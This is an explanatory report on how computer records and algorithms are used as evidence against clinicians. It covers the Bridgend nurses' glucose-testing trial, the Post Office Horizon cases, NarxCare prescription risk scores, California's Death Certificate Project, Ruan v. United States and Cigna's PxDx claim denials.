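The network caused rejections too. The hospital's server regularly gave its computers new network addresses, and uploads failed until PrecisionWeb recognised the new addresses. PrecisionWeb ran on an underpowered server that needed frequent restarts. Phillip Starling, an investigator at the patient-safety organisation ECRI, was surprised to learn this. He told the court that a software failure could have lost data, but that he did not know enough about the system to say.

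The prosecution's stronger point was that the readings were also missing from the memories of the meters that police had seized. Starling and Thimbleby both accepted that the meters were probably reliable. But Thimbleby found that at least two other meters, which police had not seized, had docked on the ward during the relevant period. Some meters had also done nearly 5,000 tests, more than twice what their memories could hold, so they no longer held the earliest results.

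### What the engineer had done

The police had worked from a selective export of about 131,000 records from PrecisionWeb. Starling had asked for the whole database but had not received it. Shortly before the hearing, the prosecution produced what it said was the entire system. Starling found that it matched the earlier export, and neither set included the reject folder.

Then the prosecution barrister produced a copy of that folder. It had been in the case papers from early on, but neither expert had seen it and nobody had recognised its importance. Crowther adjourned for two days so that Starling and Thimbleby could study it together.

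They found 18,546 rejected tests, none of which matched the missing readings. Taken alone, this helped the prosecution, but the folder was plainly incomplete. The number of accepted tests rose and fell with the number of patients and dipped on Christmas Day, as expected, while rejected tests disappeared for long periods and then briefly outnumbered accepted ones. The file names also suggested multiple deletions. The two experts agreed that the folder had lost significant amounts of data and that they could think of no explanation consistent with the folder being reliable.

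The prosecution called Nick Reece, a support specialist from Abbott, to explain how the system rejected results, but this was beyond his expertise. He revealed that he had visited the hospital in 2013 to help with problems in the system, and had moved rejected results back into the main database before anyone exported the data for the police. He had kept no notes, because he knew of no investigation and considered the work routine. He also remembered searching for particular staff numbers, but not which ones or whether he had found them.

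Thimbleby writes that the engineer deleted data, but the ruling does not go that far. One of the defence barristers acknowledged that the missing files might instead have gone back into the main database, in which case the prosecution's argument could still have had force. Because there were no notes, nobody could tell which had happened.

Crowther compared the data to a stream that splits between a tank (PrecisionWeb) and an open pool (the reject folder), from which water can evaporate or seep away. The tank's contents, however accurate, could not show what had once been in the pool. A jury that heard about the database searches would probably infer that the missing tests had never reached the hospital's systems, which the evidence could not support. He therefore excluded the evidence under section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which lets a judge keep out prosecution evidence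 that would make a trial unfair. He called the prosecution barrister's suggestion of leaving the matter to the jury "unrealistic and faintly desperate", because the experts largely agreed with each other.

The judge left the prosecution free to continue if it regarded the meters' own memories as a complete record. The prosecution offered no evidence, and the judge directed the jury to find the nurses not guilty, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *Computers make mistakes, lose data and mangle things*. Nobody had established whether the tests took place, and the ruling decided only that gaps in the database could not prove that tests had been missed.

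The defence won because its expert asked what was missing and the judge gave him time to look. Even so, the flaw emerged only after the jury had been sworn in and the experts, investigators and lawyers had spent hundreds of hours on the case.

### The colleagues who pleaded guilty

Three other nurses from the ward had already admitted wilful neglect. Rebecca Jones had made 51 false entries, Lauro Bertulano 26 and Natalie Jones four, as BBC News' *Nurses jailed over faked results* reported. Patients should have had a test every two hours, but one had gone 26 hours without. Crowther also sentenced these three, and called their conduct "clear-eyed and calculated deception". He jailed Rebecca Jones for eight months and Bertulano for four, and gave Natalie Jones a community order. The health board said an internal review had found no harm to patients.

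Seven months later the Nursing and Midwifery Council, which regulates nurses, struck off all three, according to RCNi's *Three nurses struck off for faking patient blood sugar readings*. Neither RCNi nor Thimbleby reports any action by the regulator against Cahill or Pugh.

The number of other nurses who came under suspicion is unclear. India Pollock, in *Investigation led to hospital changes*, counts 15 suspensions in the health board's investigation, while Thimbleby writes that about 70 nurses faced discipline. He argues that so many cases should have led the hospital to look for a common cause, such as a computer fault. He suggests it may not have done so because the suspects emerged one at a time, and after so many, another was no longer surprising.

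This is a good reason to check the computers, but it does not clear every nurse. The three who pleaded guilty did so before anyone had examined the reject folder, so no court tested the data against them. However, the first discrepancy involved readings on a meter that Rebecca Jones had used, and Natalie Jones accepted, through her barrister, that she had cut corners. Some nurses on the ward probably invented readings, which would have made it easier to believe that every reading missing from the records had been invented.

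After the trial, the hospital resumed disciplinary proceedings against one nurse and relied on the same data. According to the hearing's records, which the nurse showed to Thimbleby, a disciplinary case has a lower threshold of proof than a criminal one. That is true, but it does not make the data more reliable. If the database would look the same whether a nurse had skipped a test or the system had lost the result, a missing record gives an employer little reason to prefer either explanation. Thimbleby goes further, saying the data had no value at all. Crowther ruled more narrowly that the searches were "only partly relevant". An employer could reasonably have considered them alongside witnesses, meter memories and staffing records, provided it also considered what the experts had found.

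Nurses still face such allegations. The Nursing and Midwifery Council (2024) considered charges that a nurse had missed blood glucose checks during a night shift in February 2022 and made inaccurate entries in the patient's records.

### The presumption that a computer was working

Crowther decided the Bridgend case on fairness and did not discuss a rule that usually helps whoever relies on computer evidence. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly at the relevant time unless there is evidence that it was not. If a defendant can point to such evidence, the prosecution must then prove that the system was reliable.

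Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required prosecutors to show in every case that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms. The presumption that computers work properly has a practical justification, because trials routinely involve phone records, till receipts and bank statements that nobody disputes, and calling an engineer to vouch for each would waste a great deal of time. But it causes problems when a defendant does dispute a record, because the organisation that runs the computer usually holds the evidence of a fault.

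The Post Office prosecutions are the worst example. Sub-postmasters ran local branches and accounted for their takings through a system called Horizon. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office treated the money as missing and often prosecuted the sub-postmaster for theft, fraud or false accounting. It brought many of these cases itself, so it was both the alleged victim and the prosecutor, and it also held information about Horizon's faults. Sub-postmasters could say the figures were wrong but could not inspect the system to find out why.

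The Post Office insisted that Horizon was "robust" until 2019, when the High Court found its confidence misplaced. Mr Justice Fraser likened its refusal to acknowledge the problems to maintaining that the earth is flat, as the Scottish case *Colin Smith v HMA* (2024) recounts. In *Hamilton & Others v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal considered 42 convictions and quashed 39. It found that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose made the prosecutions "an affront to the conscience of the court" (quoted in the Criminal Cases Review Commission's *39 Convictions Quashed in Post Office Cases*). In 2024 Parliament took the very unusual step of quashing most of the remaining convictions by statute.

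Many sub-postmasters had pleaded guilty. In two cases the Post Office accepted a plea to false accounting only if the defendant did not mention problems with Horizon, according to the Post Office Scandal's *Seven More Convictions Quashed*. The Court of Appeal's *Richard Hawkes & Ors. v Post Office Limited* confirms that a defendant who pleaded guilty can still succeed on appeal. Rebecca Helm, in *Wrongful Conviction in England and Wales*, studied 88 convictions quashed for factual error since 2007 and identified digital evidence and guilty pleas as two of three main contributors. Many of the 88 are Post Office cases, so her results are a poor guide to how often other computer evidence misleads a court.

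The presumption and the Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew both contributed to these miscarriages of justice. If it had disclosed this, defendants could have produced the evidence needed to displace the presumption. In Bridgend the prosecution had disclosed the reject folder, but that did not help until somebody understood what it was.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how criminal courts should treat computer records and whether to change the presumption. It is uncertain how far that reform had advanced by October 2026. The government has taken clearer steps on disclosure, a separate matter. In July 2026 the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* announced plans to legislate so that police can use AI to review and summarise evidence.

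The software could help defendants if it finds documents that a tired officer would miss. But Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* observes that some of the most significant recent failures happened because nobody recognised the importance of material already found. An AI tool told to look for blood glucose results might well have accurately summarised the reject folder as thousands of failed uploads, none matching the missing tests, without showing why the folder mattered.

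### What an audit log can prove

Hospitals now hold far more data about their staff than the Bridgend database contained. The audit log of an electronic health record typically shows what a user viewed, entered or changed, and on which computer. The log is strong evidence on some points. If a doctor adds a note after a patient has died and dates it to the day before, the log will usually show the real date. It can also support a nurse who says she recorded a high temperature hours before anyone acted on it.

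A log is much weaker evidence of what a clinician knew. It can prove that somebody opened a screen, but not that she read or understood a warning on it. A clinician who kept a page of results open for three minutes may have studied it carefully or been on the telephone. One who closed an alert after a second may have ignored it or recognised it from having seen it many times before. Prosecutors and reporters have nonetheless drawn conclusions from such records, including prescribing data used to single out doctors for investigation and timings that suggest how long insurance doctors spent on a claim.

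A missing entry can also mislead. Even if Dr A's log shows that she never opened the tab with the evening's kidney result, a colleague may have read it to her. Bawa-Garba received her patient's results by telephone, so a log of her screen would not have shown what she heard.

A log also does not identify the person who used the device. The Bridgend meters recorded the staff card, and a nurse who had mislaid hers might have borrowed someone else's. Thimbleby found 80 more staff numbers than nurses' names in the database, and ten names with more than one number. Staff sometimes use hospital computers while a colleague is still logged in.

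A device can also record an action that its user did not take. In a separate article, Thimbleby (2018) describes an infusion pump that should have delivered a drug at 36 millilitres an hour. The 6 key bounced, so the pump registered one press as two and ran at 366. An investigator who trusted the log would conclude that the nurse had pressed the key twice.

### Reconstructing a decision made with AI

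These problems get harder when the system gives advice. The software may have changed by the time an investigation starts, and some AI models can give different answers to the same question. Investigators therefore can't rely on rerunning the case to find out what the clinician saw, so the hospital has to record it at the time.

| What to record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Model version and the hospital's settings | Was the system the same as the one that investigators later tested? |
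| Inputs, with the date and time of each | Did it use an old result, or lack an important one? |
| Output exactly as it appeared, including any warning | What could the clinician see without searching for it? |
| Outputs that failed, arrived late or stayed hidden | Did silence mean that all was well, or that something had broken? |
| The clinician's response, its time and any reason given | Did she accept, change or reject the advice? |
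| Later corrections, and who made them | Has anyone altered the evidence? |

In Dr A's case, the inputs would show that the software calculated the dose from a three-week-old test, and the saved output would show whether her screen displayed the test's date. An ordinary log might show only that the software proposed a dose and she accepted it, which would make her look careless and leave out the software's part in the decision.

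The fourth row comes directly from the Bridgend case. A hospital that keeps only successful outputs cannot tell whether a missing alert never fired or fired and was lost. Under the requirement in the last row, Reece would have had to record his repairs, even if they seemed routine to him.

Even a complete record would not show what the clinician was thinking. A text box where she could explain her reasons would help, but if she has to fill it in forty times a shift, she will probably type whatever closes it fastest, and an investigator may later read that as her considered judgement. Detailed logs also hold sensitive information about patients, and managers could use them to watch staff minute by minute. It might be sensible for a hospital to keep full records for high-risk decisions, such as drug doses, and less detailed ones for other decisions.

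Access to the records matters as much as their content. If only the hospital and the supplier can read them, a clinician under investigation is in much the same position as the sub-postmasters in the Post Office Horizon cases. Thimbleby recommends that hospitals regularly show staff the data collected about them and let them challenge it. He cites research from a hospital with the same Abbott devices, where staff made fewer mistakes in identifying patients after managers used the database to warn them. The Bridgend hospital had the data to do the same for years before anyone called the police.

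## Prescription databases that score patients and monitor prescribers

American states run much larger databases than the Bridgend one, which covered one hospital's blood tests. These prescription drug monitoring programs record the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense, including stimulants, sedatives and opioids (painkillers such as morphine and oxycodone). Doctors consult the records before they prescribe, and in many states they also see a score that a private company calculates from the patient's history. Medical boards and police can use the same records to investigate the doctor.

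### From the pharmacy to the doctor's screen

When a pharmacy fills a prescription for a controlled drug, it reports the sale to the state. California's database, CURES, records the drug's name, strength and quantity, the number of days it should last, the date, the prescriber, the pharmacy, and the patient's age, gender, postal code and method of payment, according to *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026). The Pennsylvania Prescription Drug Monitoring Program shares data with more than 30 others, so a doctor in Philadelphia can see what a patient collected in another state.

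The records show which prescriptions a patient collected but not whether she took them, and they don't include street drugs. Wang and colleagues add that methadone from specialised addiction clinics may also be missing, because federal confidentiality rules protect those patients.

According to Medindia's *Can Simple Email Reminders Improve Safe Prescribing?*, most states require clinicians to open an account with the prescription database and check it before prescribing opioids. Pharmacists also use the database. Each state decides who else may see it and on what conditions.

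A long list of prescriptions takes time to read, so Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss Health) sells software called NarxCare that condenses the list into graphs and three-digit scores. The scores can appear in the patient's electronic record next to pulse and blood pressure. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions* says more than 20 states use NarxCare. Some researchers give much higher figures, perhaps because the company runs the underlying databases for more than 40 states and territories.

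### How NarxCare calculates a score

Each patient gets three Narx Scores, for narcotics (opioids), sedatives and stimulants. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) explains the method. For opioids, the software totals the patient's prescribers, pharmacies, doses and days of overlapping prescriptions over four periods, from the last 60 days to the last two years. It converts each total to a value from 0 to 99, roughly the patient's percentile among everyone in the state's database, and averages the values across the four periods. Doses count for half of the final score.

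The company works through a sample patient. Opioid doses are in morphine milligram equivalents (MME), which put drugs of different strengths on one scale.

| Factor | Count in the past year | Average value (0–99) | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 15 | 77 | 1 | 77 |
| Pharmacies | 6 | 61 | 1 | 61 |
| Opioid dose | 7,358 MME | 84 | 3 | 252 |
| Sedative dose | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
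| Overlapping days | 65 | 57 | 2 | 114 |
| Total | | | 8 | 504 |

Dividing 504 by 8 gives 63, the first two digits of the score. The last digit is the number of opioid prescriptions the patient has now. She has two, so her score is 632. About 1 per cent of patients score 600 or more.

Suppose these figures belong to Ms B, an invented patient who had two hip operations last year and attends a pain clinic where the doctors rotate. Each surgeon, clinic doctor and emergency doctor who wrote her a prescription counts as a separate prescriber. If one doctor and one pharmacy had supplied the same drugs, the weighted average would be 46 and her score 462, or slightly higher because even one prescriber adds something. The company expects patients who take large amounts of opioids in line with guidelines to score between 200 and 500. Ms B's score of 632 is above that range because of how her clinic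 organises its rota. A patient who visited 15 doctors to collect pills under false pretences could have the same score.

One of Bamboo Health's examples is a man with back pain who had 17 prescribers in a year and a score of 671. The company notes that he may attend a clinic with many staff, or rely on emergency departments because he has trouble getting care. It tells clinicians to read the prescriptions behind the score and never to use the score as the sole reason for giving or refusing a drug.

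Elizabeth Amirault's account, however, suggests that some clinicians treat the score as a decision. In 2022, she was 34, had chronic pain and was waiting for a scan before a hip replacement at an Indiana hospital. She recalled a nurse practitioner telling her, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." LAist's *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, a KFF Health News story, gives only her side and relies on her memory of the conversation.

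Low scores can mislead as well. A patient who has only taken sedatives still gets a small narcotics score, because the company wants to remind the doctor that the two kinds of drug are dangerous together. A score of 000 can mean that the patient has taken nothing or, according to Bamboo Health's current help pages, that data needed for the calculation were missing. A doctor who doesn't know these conventions could wrongly suspect opioid use or overlook it.

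### What the validation studies found

*Validation and threshold identification of a prescription drug monitoring program* (Cochran, Brown and colleagues, 2021) is the main independent test of the Narx Score. The study recruited 1,523 people who were collecting opioids from 19 pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana, and compared each person's narcotics score with their answers to a World Health Organization questionnaire about substance use. The area under the curve was 0.70, which means that a randomly chosen risky user would have a higher score than a randomly chosen low-risk user about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

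Thirty-seven per cent of participants were low-risk on both the score and the questionnaire. Another 17.2 per cent were low-risk on the questionnaire but not on the score, so the score wrongly flagged nearly a third of the low-risk group. These people were more likely to be disabled and in severe pain. A further 13.4 per cent had a low score but were at moderate or high risk on the questionnaire, and they were more likely to have overdosed before.

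Cochran and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the score could be a useful first screen, with 86.5 per cent accuracy. That figure appears to count the wrongly flagged patients as successes because many of them needed help with uncontrolled pain. Counting them this way is reasonable if a pharmacist responds to a high score by asking about pain, but much less so if she refuses the prescription.

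NarxCare also has an Overdose Risk Score, from 000 to 999, but the evidence for it is weaker. Bamboo Health built the score with logistic regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with an outcome, by comparing more than 5,000 people who had died of accidental overdoses with about 500,000 living patients. The company reports a precision of 75 per cent, meaning that three-quarters of the people the model flagged had died. It also reports that the model flagged 57 per cent of the people who had died and correctly did not flag 81 per cent of the living patients.

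These three figures are consistent only if half of the people in the test had died. In the company's full data, about one in a hundred people had died, and at that rate the same model would be correct for only 3 per cent of the people it flagged. In the company's own table, 392 of the patients who scored 600 or more had died and 3,173 had not, while more than half of all the deaths were among people who scored below 300.

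Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild the Overdose Risk Score from its published description, using California's database and a large set of insurance claims, and achieved a precision of 1 to 32 per cent. They suggest that the company may have used undisclosed inputs or processing steps, or that information about the outcome may have leaked into its model. But they were also predicting different and rarer outcomes than the company did in its balanced test, which probably explains much of the low precision. In the California data, they looked for patients who started treatment for addiction, about 1 per cent of the total. They acknowledge that these differences limit the comparison, and they do not claim that the company's results are wrong.

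The score also separates high-risk from low-risk patients less well in newer data. An undated tutorial on the Texas program's website, *Overdose Risk Score*, told doctors that patients in the top band were more than 300 times as likely to die of an overdose as those in the lowest. The company's 2023 document put the odds for its top band at 29 times those of the lowest in the original data, but only 4.4 times in newer data from another state. The bands and datasets differ, so these figures do not show a single continuous decline, but a doctor who learned the tutorial's figure would badly misjudge a patient's risk today.

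Bamboo Health gives two reasons for the weaker results. More people now die from illegal opioids, which the database does not record, and more patients take buprenorphine, an opioid that treats opioid addiction but can raise the score. A patient may therefore appear to be at higher risk because she sought treatment. The company says a second version performs better.

### Whether NarxCare is a black box

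McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023) object in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* that nobody had tested whether the Overdose Risk Score improved patients' health. They compare it with STORM, a tool that the Veterans Health Administration built for its own patients. STORM's developers first checked its predictions on more than 1.1 million veterans, and researchers then ran randomised evaluations of a programme that used it. STORM also suggests what to do about a high risk. Its flaws include worse predictions for women, older veterans and veterans who are not white.

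McElfresh and colleagues also found that NarxCare's marketing described the Overdose Risk Score as a way to raise awareness, while its user guides recommended specific actions for particular scores. Appriss Health (2019) equated higher Narx Scores with higher risk, and Bamboo Health (2022) advertised "predictive risk scores", but the company now says that the Overdose Risk Score does not predict overdoses and only compares a patient's record with the records of people who died. A busy doctor would probably find it hard to act on that distinction.

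The distinction may matter more to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Wang and colleagues note that FDA guidance treats software that gives a risk score for a condition as a device that needs oversight, yet NarxCare has never gone through premarket review. In 2023 a nonprofit, the Center for U.S. Policy, asked the FDA to take NarxCare off the market as a misbranded device, according to Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023). Anson's *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* reports that the FDA rejected the petition that July on procedural grounds, but Inside Health Policy reported that the agency would look into the matter.

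In response to accusations of secrecy, Bamboo Health says it gives its clients the inputs and their weights. This is largely fair for the Narx Scores, since anyone can follow the arithmetic for the sample patient, although each state has its own percentile tables. For the Overdose Risk Score, the company has published the nine inputs in order of importance but not the full formula, which it declined to give to KFF Health News. Its clients are mostly states, hospitals and pharmacy chains, so a nurse practitioner in an emergency department may never have seen the 30-page explanation, in which case even the simpler Narx Scores are opaque to him.

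### The same records describe the prescriber

Every entry about a patient also names the prescriber. Many states use this information to send doctors report cards that compare their opioid prescribing with that of others in their specialty. Some also send threshold letters, which warn a doctor that a patient has used more than a set number of prescribers or pharmacies. NarxCare shows similar warnings on screen. By default, it flags a patient who has had more than five prescribers in a year or more than four pharmacies in 90 days, but states can set their own limits.

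States present such reports as information to help doctors, but a doctor who receives one also learns that her prescribing is being tracked. Licensing boards can also search her prescription records. In *Lewis v. Superior Court* (2017), the California Supreme Court held that the state's medical board had not violated patients' right to privacy when it searched CURES for a doctor's prescriptions without a warrant or subpoena. The investigation had begun with a complaint about the doctor's weight-loss advice.

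Police access to prescription databases depends on state law. Some states require a court order, while others require only an open investigation. Bamboo Health says it does not intend NarxCare for law enforcement, but that states decide who may see the data.

Investigators can also buy algorithms that look for suspicious doctors. Qlarant, a Maryland company, has worked with the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency that polices controlled drugs. In a promotional video, it said it could combine drug monitoring data with insurance claims, court files, property records and incarceration data. William Mapp, its chief technology officer, told KFF Health News that the algorithms were proprietary, had not been reviewed by independent experts, and would make some errors. He stressed that people decide what to do with the results. But an investigator who cannot find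 out why the software picked a doctor has much the same problem as a doctor who sees a patient's unexplained score.

The American Medical Association has complained that such algorithms led to doctors immediately losing their prescribing privileges, without due process or a review by a state board. Its spokesman, Bobby Mukkamala, gave no figures.

Some methods of choosing which prescribers to investigate are simple enough to check. *Spending Addiction*, published in October 2026 by the private spending watchdog Open the Books, ranks opioid prescribers by z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a doctor differs from the average. If the average is 100 prescriptions a year and the standard deviation is 20, a doctor who writes 140 has a z-score of 2. The group calculated z-scores for the money spent on each doctor's opioid prescriptions and regarded scores of 20 or 30 as worth investigating.

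Because the method is public, its weaknesses are easy to find. A few doctors, such as pain specialists and those who treat cancer, prescribe far more opioids than the rest, so extreme scores are less surprising than they would be for something like height. Spending also depends on a drug's price, not just the amount prescribed. A high z-score may justify reading a doctor's files, but it is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

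### California's Death Certificate Project

Medical boards usually wait for a complaint, but in 2015 the Medical Board of California began looking for cases itself, in what became known as the Death Certificate Project. It collected almost 3,000 death certificates of patients who had died of overdoses in 2012 and 2013, and searched CURES for the people who had prescribed them controlled drugs. Because the search went back three years before each death, it could identify several doctors for one patient. The project also led to investigations of nurses and physician assistants, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Reporter tracks medical board investigation into opioid prescribing* (2018).

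The board sent more than 500 letters. One reached Ako Jacintho, a San Francisco doctor, about five years after one of his patients died from a combination of methadone and Benadryl, an antihistamine. Jacintho had written the last methadone prescription and did not know the patient had died. He had two weeks to send a summary of his care and a certified copy of the records, or face fines of $1,000 a day, as Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2019) reported.

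By late August 2019 the board had investigated 469 doctors, according to figures in Clark (2019), and the cases stood as follows.

| Stage or outcome | Doctors |
|---|---|
| Investigated | 469 |
| Formally accused | 64 |
| Surrendered licence | 5 |
| Put on probation | 6 |
| Publicly reprimanded | 8 |
| Accusation withdrawn | 2 |

The other 43 accusations had none of these outcomes. About one in seven investigations had led to an accusation, and one in 25 had led to a sanction or a surrendered licence.

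A lawyer's critical account on JD Supra gives a much higher number, reporting that the board's executive director, Kimberly Kirchmeyer, acknowledged about 150 accusations in 2016–2017 that came from the project or its "progeny". This figure includes cases against other doctors whom the board noticed while searching the database, which may explain at least part of the gap.

Doctors called the project a "witch hunt" (Clark, 2019, *Doctors Say That Board's Probe Of Opioid Deaths A 'Witch Hunt'*). They complained that an investigated doctor had not necessarily written the prescription that killed the patient, who might have died months or years after that doctor's prescription. They also complained that standards had changed. Since 2002 California had required doctors to take a course that stressed the need to treat pain, and some employers linked pay to patients' ratings of their pain care.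 By the time the letters went out, official opinion had turned against generous prescribing.

The choice of cases may also have been uneven. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How one reporter accidentally stumbled on a state-wide prescribing investigation* reports that nearly a quarter of the first 23 accused doctors one reporter found worked in San Diego County, which has 11 per cent of the state's doctors. The article also says some clinicians suspected that the county's medical examiner tested for drugs more thoroughly than others, though doctors there may simply have prescribed worse. If the clinicians were right, a doctor's chance of receiving a letter depended partly on which medical examiner handled the death. Legal Reader's *Death Certificate Project Lists Doctors Cited for Narcotic Overdoses* reports that Theodore Mazer, a former president of the California Medical Association,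 said the association had asked for an outside review of whether the board was singling out specialties or regions.

There is a sound argument for what the board did. Patients who die of an overdose cannot complain, and their families may not know who prescribed the drugs. The deaths led the board to doctors it would otherwise have missed, including some who gave up their licences. The board also had to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence before revoking a licence, so a database match alone was not enough.

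But the project could find only doctors whose patients had died. Doctors who prescribed just as recklessly got no letter if their patients survived. A careful doctor who treated people with severe addictions was more likely to get one. An investigation also burdens a doctor even if it never leads to an accusation.

In October 2020 the board renamed the project the "Prescription Review Program" to give "a more positive descriptive emphasis" to its goal, according to a law blog's post, *Medical Board "Death Certificate Project"*. The method stayed the same, and the board was at that time preparing a second round, on deaths in 2019.

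### *Ruan* and the score on the screen

Prescribers can also go to prison under federal law, which makes it a crime to knowingly or intentionally distribute controlled drugs without authorisation. A prescription is authorised only if the doctor issues it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of professional practice. Prosecutors therefore have to show that a prescription fell outside usual professional practice, and for years courts disagreed about whether they also had to show that the doctor knew it did.

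In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the US Supreme Court considered the jury convictions of two doctors, Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn, for unlawfully dispensing opioids and other drugs. The government proposed that a doctor should be guilty if she had not made an objectively reasonable effort to practise properly. The court rejected this standard because it would make her guilt depend on what a hypothetical reasonable doctor would have thought. It held that once a defendant produces evidence that she was authorised to prescribe, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that she knew she was acting without authorisation or intended to do so. They can use circumstantial evidence, and the more unreasonable her claimed belief, the less likely a jury is to accept it.

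Suppose Ms B's doctor renews her oxycodone while the screen shows a score of 632, and Ms B dies of an overdose. A prosecutor would point to the score as a warning. Under *Ruan*, however, the doctor's guilt depends on what she believed about her own prescription. If the doctor opened the details, saw the surgeons and rotating clinic staff listed there, and wrote down why she thought the drug appropriate, the score would help her defence, because she could show that she saw a warning and dealt with it. If she prescribed without looking further, a jury might infer that she did not want to know.

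A doctor who sees a score of 632 without knowing how the company calculates it knows only that her patient is unusual, not that a prescription has no medical purpose. A doctor who sees a low score could cite it to justify her confidence, but it would hardly help her if the patient was visibly intoxicated.

Lawhern (2026), in *How an AI tool explained Ruan v. United States to doctors*, welcomes the ruling for making it harder to prosecute doctors. Medical boards can still discipline a doctor for careless prescribing that she sincerely thought was right. Lesly Pompy, a pain specialist in Michigan, believes that data systems helped make him a target. Police and federal agents raided his office in 2016, he lost the use of his licence a year later, and prosecutors charged him in 2018. A federal jury acquitted him of all charges in January 2023, but he was still trying to get his licence back that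 year.

Prescribers can also still face civil penalties. In late 2025, three doctors at a Colorado hospital settled claims that they had ignored "red flags" in prescriptions written between 2016 and 2023, such as high doses, dangerous combinations, early refills and patients who travelled long distances. Mondaq's *Prescribing/Dispensing "Outside The Usual Course Of Professional Practice"* reports that the doctors and the hospital agreed to pay $650,000, half of it from the hospital. Employers have rarely shared the cost in the cases so far.

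### Whether monitoring helped patients

States built these databases to reduce addiction and overdoses, and the evidence that they have done so is mixed. Researchers have linked them to a fall in opioid prescriptions, but overdoses killed 106,699 Americans in 2021, and most of those deaths involved an opioid. Many of the deaths came from illegal drugs, so even a real fall in prescriptions could prevent few of them.

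Getting more clinicians to check the prescription database may not change how they prescribe. In Minnesota, Adam Sacarny and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 7,872 clinicians who were not meeting the state's requirements to hold an account or search the database. One group received emails about their legal duty, another received emails about the clinical benefits, and a third received none. HealthDay's *Email Communications Improve Clinician Engagement With Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2026) reports that 11.8 per cent of the third group used the database. The clinical emails raised this by 14.2 percentage points and the legal ones by 26.5. Neither had a meaningful effect on prescribing that went against guidelines.

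There is less evidence on whether monitoring leads doctors to abandon patients. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has warned that some practices dismissed patients because of what the database showed, which could leave them in untreated pain. Bev Schechtman of the Doctor Patient Forum, a patients' group, said that some people who could no longer get prescriptions had turned to illegal suppliers. Cutting a dose quickly can also cause withdrawal and raise the risk of depression and suicide. These reports show that the harm occurs, but they come from warnings and from patients who sought help, so they cannot show how common it is or how much of it is due to a score.

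A doctor who fears an investigation can protect herself by prescribing less, whatever the patient needs, because the database records only what pharmacies dispensed. If she prescribes to a patient with a high score and the patient dies, the prescription is there under her name, where investigators can find it. The database has no record of her refusing a patient who then suffers at home or buys pills on the street.

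The Colorado hospital removed the choice altogether. After the settlement it adopted a policy that forbids its doctors to prescribe opioids for chronic pain.

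## Insurance denials signed by doctors in seconds

American health insurers employ doctors, called medical directors, to decide whether care that other doctors ordered was medically necessary. Medical directors never meet the patient, and the insurer does not pay for care they judge unnecessary. Many state laws require a doctor to review such a denial before it goes out. Former employees of Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, say its medical directors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

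### From the bill to the denial letter

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described Cigna's system in March 2023, using internal records and interviews with former employees. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, had designed it more than a decade earlier to save money on cheap tests. Until then, Cigna had usually just paid for these tests, because having a nurse and then a doctor process a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests.

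Muney's team listed the diagnoses that would justify each test. Cigna calls the system PxDx, for "procedure to diagnosis", and it processes claims as follows.

1. The patient has the test. Her doctor then bills Cigna, giving one code for the test and another for the diagnosis.
2. Software checks whether the diagnosis is on the list for that test.
3. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the software sends the claim to a medical director as a proposed denial.
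4. The medical director signs electronically. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".
5. Cigna sends the patient a letter over the medical director's signature, stating that the test was not medically necessary.
6. The patient can appeal, or her doctor can send the claim again with a different diagnosis code.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of these letters about a $350 vitamin D test. His own doctor had ordered the test because of his bone pain, and it found a deficiency. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the blood test, and Cigna paid.

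PxDx is much less opaque than a machine-learning model. Cigna publishes its coverage policies, so a medical director could look up why the software had rejected a claim. But according to former employees, the medical directors knew almost nothing about the patients. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even basic information such as gender.

### One hundred hours for 300,000 denials

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the internal records. That comes to about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks for one doctor. At five minutes a claim, the same work would have taken about 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for the two months.

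The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in January and February of that year. At the average speed, that would take about 40 hours. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared.

Doctors may have stopped to look at some claims, since the figure is only an average, but they had little time to do so. Spending one minute on one claim in every hundred would have used up half of the 100 hours.

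The savings depended on this speed. Cigna estimated in 2014 that adding a nerve test to the list would lead it to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, and it added the test. If a proper review cost a few hundred dollars, reviewing each claim would have cost more than denying it saved.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) presented PxDx as a simple process that helps doctors get paid faster for common, cheap procedures. In a fuller account, Cigna says it applies PxDx to about 50 tests and treatments, such as vitamin D tests and chemical peels, and automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims. Those figures are compatible with ProPublica's 300,000 denials in two months, which would be the other 6 per cent if PxDx handled about five million claims in that time.

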